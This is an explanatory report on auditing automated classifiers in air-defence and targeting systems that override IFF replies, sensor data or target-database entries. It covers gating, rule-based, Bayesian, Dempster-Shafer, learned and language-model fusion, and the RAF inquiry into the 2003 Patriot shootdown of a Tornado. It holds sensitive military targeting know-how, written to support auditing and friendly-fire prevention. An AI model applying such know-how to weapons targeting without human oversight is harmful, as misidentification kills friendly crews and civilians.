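# Auditing automated classifiers that override sensor or database identification of targets

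## What it means to override an identification

Air-defence and targeting systems use software, here called a classifier, to identify objects such as fighters, airliners, missiles, barracks and schools. The classifier draws on several sources, which occasionally disagree. Suppose a missile battery's radar is tracking an object descending steeply and fast towards the battery. Its speed, height and angle of descent match the classifier's stored description of an enemy missile, but a correctly encrypted radio reply from the object identifies it as a friendly aircraft. The operator's screen can show only one symbol for the object. If the classifier displays the missile symbol, it has overridden the reply.

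Nobody at the battery yet has the facts to tell whether that was a mistake. The reply may be genuine, and the pilot may just be descending to land. Or an enemy may have recorded a friendly reply and be playing it back. Auditing such a classifier means finding out, over many such decisions, how often it was right to override the identification.

### Where an identity comes from

The radio reply in the example belongs to a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which one side sends a coded question and a transponder on the friendly craft sends back a coded answer. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, describes the Mark XII version. The question is sent as radio pulses at 1.03 gigahertz, and the answer comes back at 1.09 gigahertz. In the unencrypted modes, the spacing between two pulses identifies the question, and the answer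 can take 4,096 values, enough to single out one aircraft. The encrypted mode, Mode 4, starts with four timing pulses, followed by up to 32 more that prove the question is friendly. The transponder ignores any question that fails this check. Mode 4 dates from the 1960s, and Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) gave 30 June 2020 as the Pentagon's deadline for converting to its successor, Mode 5.

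A valid reply is positive evidence of a friend, but silence is not positive evidence of an enemy, because the Office of Technology Assessment lists many innocent explanations for it. The transponder may have failed, or someone may be jamming the signal. The aircraft may be neutral, such as an airliner, which answers the civil modes but has no key for the encrypted one. Pilots also turn their transponders off. Several told the Office that they did so in Vietnam on entering enemy airspace, because they feared that a hostile query would trigger a reply and give them away. The newer Mode 5 also identifies only friendly craft that carry a transponder, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

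Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and one hostile one cross a sector, and 2 per cent of the friendly transponders don't work. Twenty of the 21 aircraft that send no reply are then friendly.

Other sources work without the object's cooperation. Radar gives its position and speed, and can also help identify it. The spinning fan blades of a jet engine shift the frequency of the echo in a pattern characteristic of that engine. The pattern identifies only the engine, and the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same one. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and stretches over some 300 metres, so an aircraft shows up as a blob. A pulse of a few nanoseconds is only a metre or two long and can pick out separate parts of the airframe, which software then compares with a catalogue of known aircraft seen from every angle. Radio and radar transmissions from the object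 also help identify it, because each type of set has its own frequencies and pulse shapes.

Software that recognises targets in images also works by comparison. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, explained that such programs match sensor data against a stored database, and that their performance depends on how complete that database is. Even a perfect match identifies only the type of equipment, which is an unreliable guide to allegiance. In the 1991 Gulf War, Syrian allies of the United States drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy, and Iraq flew the same French aircraft as France.

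Many identities come from another unit over a data link, and the receiving unit often can't check them. Artillery, for example, relies on a forward observer it can't see. When the Office of Technology Assessment studied Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, Patriot batteries could not establish on their own that an aircraft was hostile. They relied on higher headquarters, whose messages could come late when a large battle saturated the network.

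Records can also identify a target. A flight plan, the route and timetable that a crew files before take-off, can identify an aircraft because an object in the right place at the right time is probably the flight in the plan. Records matter most for buildings, which don't move or reply to IFF signals. A target database holds the coordinates of a site and what analysts believe it is used for. A no-strike list holds sites that forces are not to attack, such as hospitals and schools. Unlike an IFF reply, which is seconds old when the classifier receives it, a database entry may be years old, and the building may have changed hands since the entry was made.

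### From sources to labels

The display reduces all this to a few labels. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) lists pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. Pending means that nobody has evaluated the object yet, while unknown means that someone has evaluated it but could not identify it. The two are easy to confuse at a glance because *Military Symbols for Land Operations*, a soldier's handbook, prints both in yellow. It prints friends in blue, neutrals in green and hostiles in red.

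US air-defence doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), names the authority to identify a target separately from the authority to engage it, so a label is not itself an order to fire. The rules of engagement connect the two, and they can lead to opposite actions for the same label, such as "unknown". The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts two cases. Defenders of an aircraft carrier in wartime assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it proves that it is friendly or at least harmless. Interceptor pilots defending a wide area assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they have positive evidence that it isn't.

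### What counts as an override

An override is an automated decision to discard, outweigh or replace the identity that an identification source has given.

Software discards an identity when it excludes that identity from the classification. For example, it might reject an IFF reply because the timing looks wrong, and then treat the object as though no reply had come. It often then classifies the object as "unknown".

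When a classifier outweighs an identification, the identification still counts in the calculation, but other evidence counts for more. Suppose the software starts with even odds that the object is a friend. The identification reply multiplies those odds by 20, but the missile-like flight path divides them by 100. The odds that the object is a friend are then one to five, so the screen shows it as hostile even though the software gave the reply its full weight.

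In a replacement, the classifier's label overwrites the existing one. For example, a database lists a building as a school, an image classifier labels it a barracks, and the system changes the entry to "barracks". This is probably the form of override that is hardest to notice afterwards, because anyone who opens the file later sees no sign of the disagreement unless the system kept the earlier entry.

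Three other kinds of event can be mistaken for overrides when seen from outside the system, and auditors who make this mistake will search for the wrong fault.

A classifier that guesses a target's identity when no identification has arrived is not overriding anything, however bad the guess. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 had queried the aircraft and received no answer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Software that treats a missing reply as evidence against an object may be making a poor inference, but the remedy is to change how it handles missing data, not how much it trusts the data it receives.

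A system can also attach a correct identification to the wrong track, which is the record it keeps of one moving object. A transponder broadcasts its reply in all directions, and the system that sent the query works out which aircraft replied from where the radar was pointing. This can fail when two aircraft are close together. Radar tracks can also get mixed up. When an enemy aircraft flies near a friendly one, the radar may receive a single echo, and once the echoes separate again, the radar data cannot show which aircraft took off from the enemy airfield. Sharing tracks between systems adds more chances of error. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that American air-defence systems lacked the ability to match up tracks from different sensors. In all these cases, a friendly aircraft can be labelled hostile after giving a valid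 reply, even though the classifier did not reject the reply, because the reply was never attached to that aircraft's track.

The distinction is sometimes unclear. Suppose software classifies an object as a missile and, because a missile cannot answer an IFF query, attributes the reply to the aircraft next to it. Nominally, the software has only reassigned the reply, but an auditor should count this as discarding because the software used its own classification of the object to decide which evidence about the object to admit.

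The last case is a human overruling the machine. This is what "override" usually means in everyday use, so the word can be a little misleading here. An operator who corrects the classifier has not produced an automated override. If the software has already swapped a label and an operator then clicks "confirm", the override is still automated.

### Four outcomes and two directions

Whether an override was good depends on whether the source was right, and judging that requires knowing what the object really was. There are four possible outcomes, because the classifier can override or accept the source's identification, and that identification can be right or wrong.

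| | Classifier defers to the source | Classifier overrides the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Source right** | Correct identity stands | Harmful override |
| **Source wrong** | Missed correction | Justified override, if the new identity is right |

A database might list a building as a barracks, and the classifier might relabel it a weapons store when it is in fact a clinic. Under the condition in the last cell, this override does not count as justified, because the new label is also wrong. Discarding an identification raises a similar difficulty. If the software throws out a counterfeit friendly reply and leaves the object as "unknown", it has removed a false identity without supplying a true one. Auditors have to decide how to score such cases before they start counting, because there could be many of them.

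Missed corrections are also easy to forget because the classifier accepted the source's identification, leaving no disagreement on record. A classifier that never overrides its source will never make a harmful override, but it will also accept every outdated record and counterfeit reply.

An override can also be toward engagement, making an attack on the object more likely, or away from engagement, making one less likely. Detecting that an enemy is replaying a friendly reply can justify the first, and detecting that a listed barracks is now a school can justify the second.

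A harmful override toward engagement can kill a force's own people, an airliner's passengers, or people inside a building that was correctly on the no-strike list. A harmful override away from engagement lets a real attacker through. Even people who worry mainly about the first harm should take the second seriously. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that overly strict precautions against friendly fire can lead to more deaths from enemy attack than they prevent. How many more depends on whether there are other defences behind the one the enemy gets past. The loss of a friendly aircraft is the same in both of the study's cases, but an enemy who gets past one layer of a deep defence meets the next, while one who gets past a carrier's defenders has reached the carrier.

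An auditor also can't tell from the labels alone whether an override makes engagement more or less likely. Suppose the software discards a friendly reply and displays the aircraft as "unknown". Near the carrier, where defenders treat unknowns as hostile, this makes engagement much more likely. Under the rules for defending a wide area, the same change may have no immediate effect, though the aircraft has lost a protection it was entitled to. An auditor who has the classifier's log but not the rules of engagement in force that day will misjudge cases like this.

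### Testing, monitoring and auditing

Before use, the developer or buyer tests the classifier on objects whose identity they already know and records what it does, including when a source and the sensors conflict. During use, operators monitor the classifier by counting its overrides and watching for changes in how often they occur and against which sources.

Auditing is an independent examination of test results or operating records. When examining test results, an auditor checks whether the test cases resembled the conditions of real use and included enough disagreements between the source and the classifier to assess overrides. When examining operating records, an auditor samples decisions and tries to establish what each object was, using evidence that neither the source nor the classifier supplied. The auditors should not be the people who built the classifier or who will be blamed for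 its errors.

Dougherty had already recommended that the Air Force set up an independent body to characterise and certify target-recognition systems before purchase, much as an existing facility did for inertial navigation. Such a body would do some of the testing itself, so testing and auditing sometimes overlap in practice.

Independence also matters after a fault is found. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the 2003 Iraq war, which it said was hardly surprising because many training exercises had already shown the same problem. Its members were puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. It seems that nobody outside the programme had the standing to demand an answer about the repair.

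## How a classifier comes to reject or replace an identification

The classifier at the missile battery could have assigned the missile symbol in several ways. It might have discarded the friendly reply because the reply's position did not match the track, applied a written rule about speed and descent, or calculated that the flight path made a missile more probable despite the reply. The operator would see the same symbol in each case. An auditor has to find out which method produced it, because each method fails differently and leaves different records.

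### Gating

A tracking system predicts where each object will be next and ignores reports that fall too far from that position. This limit is called a gate. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that gates are useful because, in dense traffic, they can cut the candidate reports for each track from dozens to a handful.

Metres are a poor measure of "nearby", because a radar's errors are larger in some directions than in others. Trackers use the squared Mahalanobis distance instead:

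d² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

Here ν is the gap between the report and the prediction, and S is a matrix that describes how large such gaps normally are in each direction and how they vary together. When the gaps in two directions are unrelated, the formula divides each gap by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. For example, if the standard deviation is 50 metres along the radar beam and 100 metres across it, a report 100 metres too far out and 200 metres to one side scores 2² + 2² = 8. A report another 50 metres to that side scores 2² + 2.5² = 10.25.

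If the errors follow a normal distribution, 99 per cent of valid two-dimensional reports score below 9.21. A gate at that value accepts the first report and drops the second. It also drops about 1 in 100 valid reports, even when the system works as designed.

Discarding a report that falls outside the gate hardly matters for position, since another report soon follows. It matters more for identity, because an IFF reply arrives with a position attached, and if that position falls outside the gate, the identity is discarded too. This is an override by discarding, although the programmer who set the gate may never have thought about identity.

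The real rejection rate can also be higher than the nominal one. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) simulated 1,200 runs of a tracker, each 120 steps long, in which every report was valid. A 95 per cent gate should have dropped 5 per cent of the reports, but it dropped 6.4 per cent. This is probably because valid reports tend to fall outside the gate when the tracker's prediction is off, and dropping a report leaves the prediction uncorrected, which makes another rejection more likely.

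The rejection rate rose to 9 per cent when the tracker set its own noise estimate. Many trackers estimate sensor noise only from the reports they have accepted, which leaves out those that fit poorly. In Or's two-dimensional case, d² should average 2, but it averages only about 1.69 among accepted reports. The tracker therefore cut its noise estimate to about 80 per cent of the true value, which tightened the gate. Correcting for the excluded reports brought the rejection rate back to about 6 per cent.

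Some designs limit a stray report's influence without dropping it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) describes a filter that does this for motion estimates from a neural network. If an estimate's d² is four times the 99 per cent threshold, the filter quadruples the error variance it assumes for that estimate. The filter still discards tracks of visual features on the spacecraft outright, at half the usual 95 per cent threshold. Its designers found that setting by trial and error in simulation. If the noise model were exact, it would reject about 43 per cent of valid tracks with five observations. That may be acceptable for a camera that tracks more features than it needs, but it would be a very poor setting for an IFF reply that arrives only once.

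To find a gating override afterwards, an auditor needs the rejected report, the prediction, the matrix S and the threshold. A log of only the accepted reports will look normal even when overrides have occurred. Nearly all diagnostics of this kind in practical use rely only on the accepted reports, as Or points out.

### Fixed rules

A rule compares measurements from an object's track with limits that people have set. A hypothetical rule might label the object a missile if it flies faster than 600 metres a second, descends more steeply than 30 degrees and is closing on the battery.

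Rules can misclassify targets close to a threshold. If the radar reads 2 per cent high, a fighter diving at 590 metres a second can cross the speed threshold and be labelled a missile. The order of the rules can also cause errors. If the flight-profile rule runs first and assigns a label, a later rule that identifies aircraft with a valid encrypted reply as friendly may never run. Aircraft systems use a related kind of rule, which compares redundant sensors and rejects the reading that disagrees with the others.

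Some rules classify aircraft only by location. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, describes missile engagement zones, strips of airspace closed to friendly aircraft. Defenders may treat anything inside as hostile. Friendly aircraft cross through corridors, which have to move often because the enemy can watch where the traffic goes. Under this rule, a friendly pilot who flies yesterday's corridor counts as hostile, whatever the transponder replies. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly aircraft violated the US Army's air-defence areas numerous times. The chapter reports no friendly-fire losses from the ground and attributes this to standing orders not to fire Patriot missiles at aircraft.

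Rules can also check the identification source. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a naval system built by Airbus that receives AIS, the radio broadcasts in which ships give their name, type, position and course. AIS is easy to fake, so the system compares each broadcast with stored records and intelligence. If the discrepancy is large enough, the system alerts the operator, who can suppress the AIS data or declare the ship a spoofing target. The override would be automated only if the software suppressed the data by itself.

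Rules are the easiest of the mechanisms to audit if the log records which rule fired, the version of the rule set and the measured values. Anyone can then repeat the comparison by hand. The log can't explain why the limit was chosen, so if nobody recorded the reason for setting it at 600 metres a second, the auditor can establish that the software followed the rule but not whether the rule was any good.

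### Bayesian combination

The missile rule gives the same answer however many missiles are in the air. Bayesian combination accounts for how common each kind of object is. It starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that an object is hostile before any evidence arrives, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more likely a hostile object is to produce that evidence than a friendly one.

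Suppose, as an illustration, that there is one hostile missile for every 4,000 friendly aircraft, a ratio that comes from an inquiry into Patriot's use in the 2003 Iraq war. A battery detects an object whose flight profile is 500 times more likely for a missile than for a friendly aircraft. The battery sends an IFF query and gets no reply. Missiles never reply, and friendly aircraft fail to reply 5 per cent of the time, so silence is 20 times more likely from a missile.

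| | Friends fail to reply 5% of the time | Friends fail to reply 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, hostile to friendly | 1 to 4,000 | 1 to 4,000 |
| After the flight profile (× 500) | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| After the missing reply (× 20 or × 5) | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.6 |
| Probability that the object is hostile | about 71% | about 38% |

Both columns describe the same object, with the same radar data and no transponder reply. The classification changes from probably hostile to probably friendly because someone entered a different transponder failure rate.

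The same arithmetic applies when a valid friendly reply does arrive. Suppose that friends give one 95 per cent of the time, and that a hostile object counterfeits one 1 per cent of the time. With prior odds of 1 to 4,000, the probability that the object is hostile is then about 0.13 per cent, and the reply stands. If the designers had started from even odds instead, perhaps because that seemed neutral, the probability would be 84 per cent, and the software would override the reply. An auditor who finds a Bayesian classifier overruling encrypted replies should probably check the prior first.

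NATO's version is the Identification Data Combining Process, which *STANAG 4162* (2009) covers. The standard has since had a newer edition. Bodenmüller's public account explains the steps clearly.

Each source first makes a declaration, such as "reply received" or "no reply received". The software looks up the declaration in a table called the source probability matrix, which holds the probability of each declaration for each property the source can detect. For IFF, the property might be whether the object carries a working transponder with the right key. The lookup produces a short list of probabilities called a likelihood vector.

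A second table, the mapping matrix, translates the source's own terms into common classes, typically own forces, enemy forces and non-aligned, each divided into civil and military. This table could supply the transponder failure rate in the worked example. Suppose 4 per cent of friendly aircraft have no working transponder, and a working one fails to answer 1 per cent of queries. The chance that a friendly aircraft does not reply is then 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.01, or about 5 per cent. The process allows different mapping matrices for different conditions, such as jamming.

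The software then multiplies the vectors from all the sources, class by class, and applies the prior, which the standard calls the force mix ratio. This gives a probability for each class. To choose a label, the software uses a loss table, which sets out how bad it would be to display each label for each true class. It weights the losses by the probabilities and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss.

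The last step can reverse the result of the earlier ones. Suppose calling a friend hostile carries a loss of 10 and calling an enemy a friend carries a loss of 20. At a 38 per cent probability of hostile, the label "hostile" has an expected loss of about 6.2 and "friend" about 7.7, so the software recommends "hostile" for an object that is more likely to be friendly. Commanders may want this in wartime, and Bodenmüller says separate loss tables apply when the alert state changes or a target enters a self-defence zone. An auditor who examines only the probabilities will not understand why the label changed.

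The process also flags conflicts between sources: when one source makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely, when two sources each strongly favour a different class, or when two vectors are too far apart overall. It also compares the combined evidence with the prior. The flags go to the operator but, in Bodenmüller's description, do not stop the calculation, so the process can produce a label even when its sources strongly disagree.

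How well this works is hard to judge from outside. Stroscher and Schneider, who had helped to develop the standard, describe in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* a prototype they built for a German air-defence control centre and ran on simulated and live data. They examined how much imprecise prior data affected the result and called the answer satisfactory, but published no figures. Bodenmüller says that results could not be published without disclosing restricted information. Stroscher and Schneider's assurance may be justified for most tracks, where the evidence strongly favours one identification, but it can't be true of every track, as the change from 71 to 38 per cent shows. They also reported that live data behaved differently from what the specifications suggested, and that the parameters could be set properly only through intensive testing.

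In principle, an auditor who has the declarations, the matrices, the force mix ratio and the loss table used at the time can recalculate the label and see which number decided it. This information is often lost at the data link. Bodenmüller notes that links such as Link 16 pass on only the final identity, so the receiving unit can't see how it was derived. He prefers to exchange the likelihood vectors.

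### Dempster-Shafer combination

Bayesian software must divide probability among the individual classes, even with almost no evidence. Dempster-Shafer combination can assign belief to a group, such as "fighter or airliner", without dividing it among the members. This suits sensors that can rule out some classes but can't identify a single one. Peri's *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* describes a test bed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that used both methods to identify aircraft types from intercepted radio emissions and radar recognition.

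To combine two sources, the software multiplies each belief from the first by each belief from the second and assigns the product to the possibilities they share. For example, "fighter or airliner" and "airliner or bomber" share "airliner". Where two beliefs share nothing, the product counts as conflict. The classical rule discards the conflict and scales up the remainder so that it adds up to 100 per cent.

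Combining identifications from sensors that conflict can produce a badly wrong result. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) illustrates this with a well-known puzzle about two doctors, which can be restated for aircraft. One sensor assigns 99 per cent probability to an airliner and 1 per cent to a missile. Another assigns 99 per cent to a fighter and 1 per cent to a missile. The missile is the only identification they share, and the product of its two probabilities is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Once the software discards the conflict and rescales, it assigns 100 per cent to a missile, which was very unlikely according to both sensors. Multiplying the probabilities in the Bayesian way gives the same answer.

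Farrell's remedy is the transferable belief model, which keeps the conflict. It assigns 0.01 per cent to the missile and 99.99 per cent to the empty set, meaning that the object may be something outside the list. This reflects the evidence much better, but the model's decision formula divides by the belief outside the empty set, which again gives the missile 100 per cent. The remedy therefore works only if the display or the log includes the conflict figure alongside the final probability.

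The fault is arguably in the inputs as much as in the rule. The first sensor gave a fighter a belief of exactly zero, meaning it was impossible, which no real sensor can justify. If each sensor had moved 1 per cent of its belief from its most likely candidate to "could be anything", the classical rule would have given about 49 per cent each to airliner and fighter and 1.5 per cent to the missile. An auditor should search the inputs for zeros. The auditor should also ask for the amount of conflict before rescaling, because without it there is no way to tell whether the sensors agreed on a label or it was only what remained after they disagreed.

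### Learned fusion

Unlike the methods so far, in which a person wrote down the weights, a learned classifier derives them from examples. Developers give it recorded tracks, images and replies together with the correct identities, and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match those identities. In use, it takes the same kinds of data and produces a label or a set of probabilities. It may have no explicit rule for rejecting a reply, yet training can still have led it to ignore replies whenever the flight path looks like a missile's.

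Whether that is sensible depends on the training recordings. If they contain few genuine replies from steeply descending aircraft, the classifier has had little chance to learn how to treat them.

Feeding a neural network's output into a Bayesian process creates a subtler problem, because that output may reflect how common each object was in the training images as well as the new image itself. In Bodenmüller's system, a network recognises objects in camera images. Its output is already a list of probabilities, so the software fuses it directly as a likelihood vector, although the two are different. Suppose the training images showed ten lorries for every ambulance, and the network gives odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is a lorry. If those odds already include the 10-to-1 training mix, the image itself slightly favours an ambulance. The fusion step would still treat the 9 to 1 as evidence from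 the image and then apply the local mix of vehicles on top. Bodenmüller describes no correction for this.

A classifier leaves little record of why it rejected or replaced an identification unless somebody planned for one. Auditors learn little from reading the model's weights. The practical course is to keep the exact inputs and model version, so that auditors can rerun the case with the identification reply removed or reversed and see whether the label changes.

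### Language models and retrieved records

A language model can also be the component that weighs a record. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents or database entries and places them in the model's input along with the question. The model also has information from its training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge or prior. Suppose the database entry describes a site as a school, but the model's training text described it as a barracks. If the model reports a barracks, its answer is an override.

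The published experiments concern general question answering, so their rates don't carry over to targeting, but they show how unstable the choice between record and prior can be. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In a 2021 experiment, researchers replaced correct names in passages with wrong ones, and about 47 per cent of the answers from seven models did not follow the passage. In a 2024 experiment, models followed a conflicting document shown alone, but tended not to follow it when evidence for their original answer had been shown first.

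Instructions don't reliably control which source a model uses. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models told to use only the supplied text still drew on their own knowledge, and that models told to ignore the text still drew on it. An instruction such as "always trust the database" is therefore weak evidence that the model did so.

The prior also seems stronger for familiar facts. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to the retrieved text when their internal confidence is low. If the same holds for places, harmful overrides would be more likely at famous sites and missed corrections more likely at obscure ones, where the model would accept an outdated entry because it has no conflicting information in memory.

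Developers can make a model rely more on the record, but the model then becomes more likely to accept a record that is wrong. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) reports that common techniques for giving supplied text more weight override the model's correct knowledge when the text is wrong. Its benchmark separately scores cases where the model should accept the text and cases where it should resist it. A new method that switches between strategies raised the exact-match score on the second kind from below 6 to between 16 and 33, without lowering the score on the first. Even then, the models mostly failed to give the right answer when the text was wrong.

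*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that no fixed preference can work, because the right choice depends on how often the retrieved texts are correct in a particular deployment. It treats the choice as a Bayesian problem and lets the user set the prior probability that the retrieved texts are correct. The worked example raises the same problem, since a database with 1 wrong entry in 1,000 deserves much more deference than one with 1 in 10, and someone still has to find out the database's error rate.

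Records can also contradict each other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that language models were consistently biased towards whichever evidence came earlier in the input. The identity assigned to a target could then depend on the order in which a search tool returned two files.

The written explanation that comes with a classifier's answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer, because the explanation is another output of the same model. Auditors get better evidence by running the question again with the record removed, altered or moved to a different position. To learn what the model would have answered without the record, they have to start a fresh run that leaves it out. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) instead uses a procedure that asks the model for its own answer while the retrieved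 text is already visible, and acknowledges that this answer isn't context-free.

### Evidence counted twice

Most of these methods multiply pieces of evidence, which is valid only if the pieces are independent given the object's true class. Stroscher and Schneider state this assumption for the NATO process.

The object in the earlier example has a 71 per cent probability of being hostile, or odds of 2.5 to 1. A second unit now reports over the network that the flight profile looks like a missile's, and the software multiplies the odds by 500 again. They rise to 1,250 to 1, or 99.9 per cent. Some of that increase is justified if the second unit has its own radar, but none of it is if the unit was only passing on the first unit's track. This mistake is easy to make when units send only final labels over a data link, because the receiver can't tell where the labels came from. In the worst case,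 a unit receives its own label back from a neighbour and counts it as confirmation.

Sources can also be dependent when they share no equipment. The worked example treated the steep descent and the missing reply as separate clues, but battle damage can both knock out an aircraft's transponder and force it down quickly. If half of all friendly aircraft on such a flight path fail to reply, a missing reply is only twice as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, and the probability that the object is hostile drops from 71 to 20 per cent. Testing the radar and the transponder separately would not reveal this error.

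*STANAG 4162* has a chapter titled "Fusion options regarding dependencies", so its drafters knew of the problem. Neither Bodenmüller nor Stroscher and Schneider describe those options. An auditor needs a record of where each piece of evidence originated, so that two messages from one radar count only once.

### An identity on the wrong track

All these calculations assume that the evidence is attached to the right track.

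A common method of association takes the report closest to the prediction. Or's analysis shows why a close fit is poor evidence that the choice was correct. With two candidates inside a 95 per cent gate, the average d² of the chosen one is about 0.91, less than half the nominal value of 2, because the tracker picked the smaller. In a more crowded sky, the tracker has more candidates to choose from, so the fit looks even better.

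When a hostile track and a civilian track cross, the system may be unable to tell which is which afterwards. Farrell's method then gives both tracks the same mixed identity, which he calls entanglement. If later evidence shows that one is civilian, the software deduces that the other is the adversary. Farrell describes this as a powerful deduction that shortens the time to a targeting decision.

This deduction is also risky because it labels the second aircraft hostile without any new observation of it, based only on a sensor report about its neighbour. If the new evidence is a late photograph with a one in ten chance of showing the other aircraft, the deduction has the same chance of being backwards, labelling the civilian hostile and the adversary civilian. Farrell's framework provides a more cautious way of combining evidence when it is unclear which aircraft the evidence describes, but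 the software has to recognise that doubt first.

Identities also pass between tracks when a radar loses an object and later detects one that may be the same. Joining the old track to the new one, which Farrell calls stitching, gives the new track the old one's point of origin and inferred intent. If the join is wrong, an airliner can be recorded as having departed from an enemy airfield. An auditor who sees only the current track will find a consistent history, so the log has to keep every merge, split and join, along with the alternatives the software rejected.

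## What investigations of air-defence shootdowns found

In March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter after identifying it as a cruise missile. No published finding shows that a classifier overruled a friendly reply in any of these shootdowns. In the best-documented case, a British Tornado, no reply reached the battery, and the classifier classified the aircraft without one. On Gettysburg, the equipment probably lost the identification before anyone could use it. There is too little public evidence to tell whether a classifier overruled a reply from the other aircraft shot down in 2003, an F/A-18.

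### The Tornado, March 2003

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. The pilot had just begun to descend when the Patriot missile hit at 17,938 feet and killed both crew, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The track was coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. The battery queried the track, received no answer and fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

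Patriot recognised missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The order of events is unclear. In the ministry's account, the symbol appeared before the query, but the missing reply is also listed among the causes of the symbol. If the software had already taken the missing reply into account, and the crew then treated it as confirmation of the symbol, the same evidence was counted twice.

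The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, but it still had to explain the missing IFF reply largely by elimination. Ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board was satisfied that he had not turned the system off. It also ruled out external damage. That left a fault, most likely a power failure, because investigators had discovered that some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The IFF fault is therefore well supported but still presumed, since nobody has demonstrated the particular failure.

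The board also could not determine when the fault began. It found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission. A British missile unit near the base regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and had logged no fault with this one. The transponder may have been working at take-off, or the unit may never have checked it. Auditors often face this problem with logs that record only faults, because such logs don't distinguish a passed check from one that was never made.

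Whatever the cause, the battery had no identification to override. The board also concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the missile classification and the engagement. If so, this version of Patriot gave priority to a valid encrypted reply, at least when determining whether a target was an anti-radiation missile. The public summary mentions no replay or test that supports this conclusion, so it may rest only on how the criteria were written.

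The battery had few other ways to identify the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. It also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board thought the lack of communications equipment might have made the codes harder to get, and it counted both problems as contributory factors.

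The air-defence crew's lack of an air picture from other units probably mattered more than the missing Mode 1 codes. A power failure that disabled the Tornado's Mode 4 could well have disabled Mode 1 too, and the codes would then have made no difference. Information from other units did not depend on the Tornado's transponder. The board judged that a better view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

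Waiting to fire might also have prevented the shootdown, because the board found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The missile label was therefore likely to be temporary, and a test that checks only the final label on each track would have missed the error.

### The RAF board and McCarthy

The board listed eight contributory factors, including the missile criteria and misleading instructions for aircrew flying without IFF. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The Register (2004) gave a simpler account, reporting a "system error" linked to the aircraft's IFF and quoting a description of the American troops as inexperienced. The Ministry of Defence's summary instead describes the crew as fully trained but criticises the training itself, which had taught them to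 react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

A decade later, McCarthy (2013) re-examined the same accident in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. He used a method developed by his supervisor, Nancy Leveson, in which the analyst starts from the constraints that should have kept the system safe, rather than looking for the first failure in a chain of events. Examples of these constraints are "aircraft must identify themselves when asked" and "there must be another way to identify them if that fails". The analyst then works up through each level of command to establish who should have enforced each constraint, what those people knew, and what they wrongly believed.

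McCarthy had no new evidence and took the facts of the accident from the published British and American summaries. He differs from the board mainly in how far up the chain of command he places responsibility.

| | RAF board | McCarthy |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria | Too broad for the threat in Iraq | Battalion headquarters could have passed narrower criteria by voice for the crew to type in |
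| Missing communications | Deprived the crew of a wider air picture | Commanders knowingly let the battery work alone when its equipment was late |
| IFF on the Tornado | Failed without warning the aircrew | Someone should also have noticed the lack of replies during the mission |
| Airspace procedures | Did not allow for the position of Patriot batteries | Air and land headquarters failed to coordinate, despite having liaison staff |

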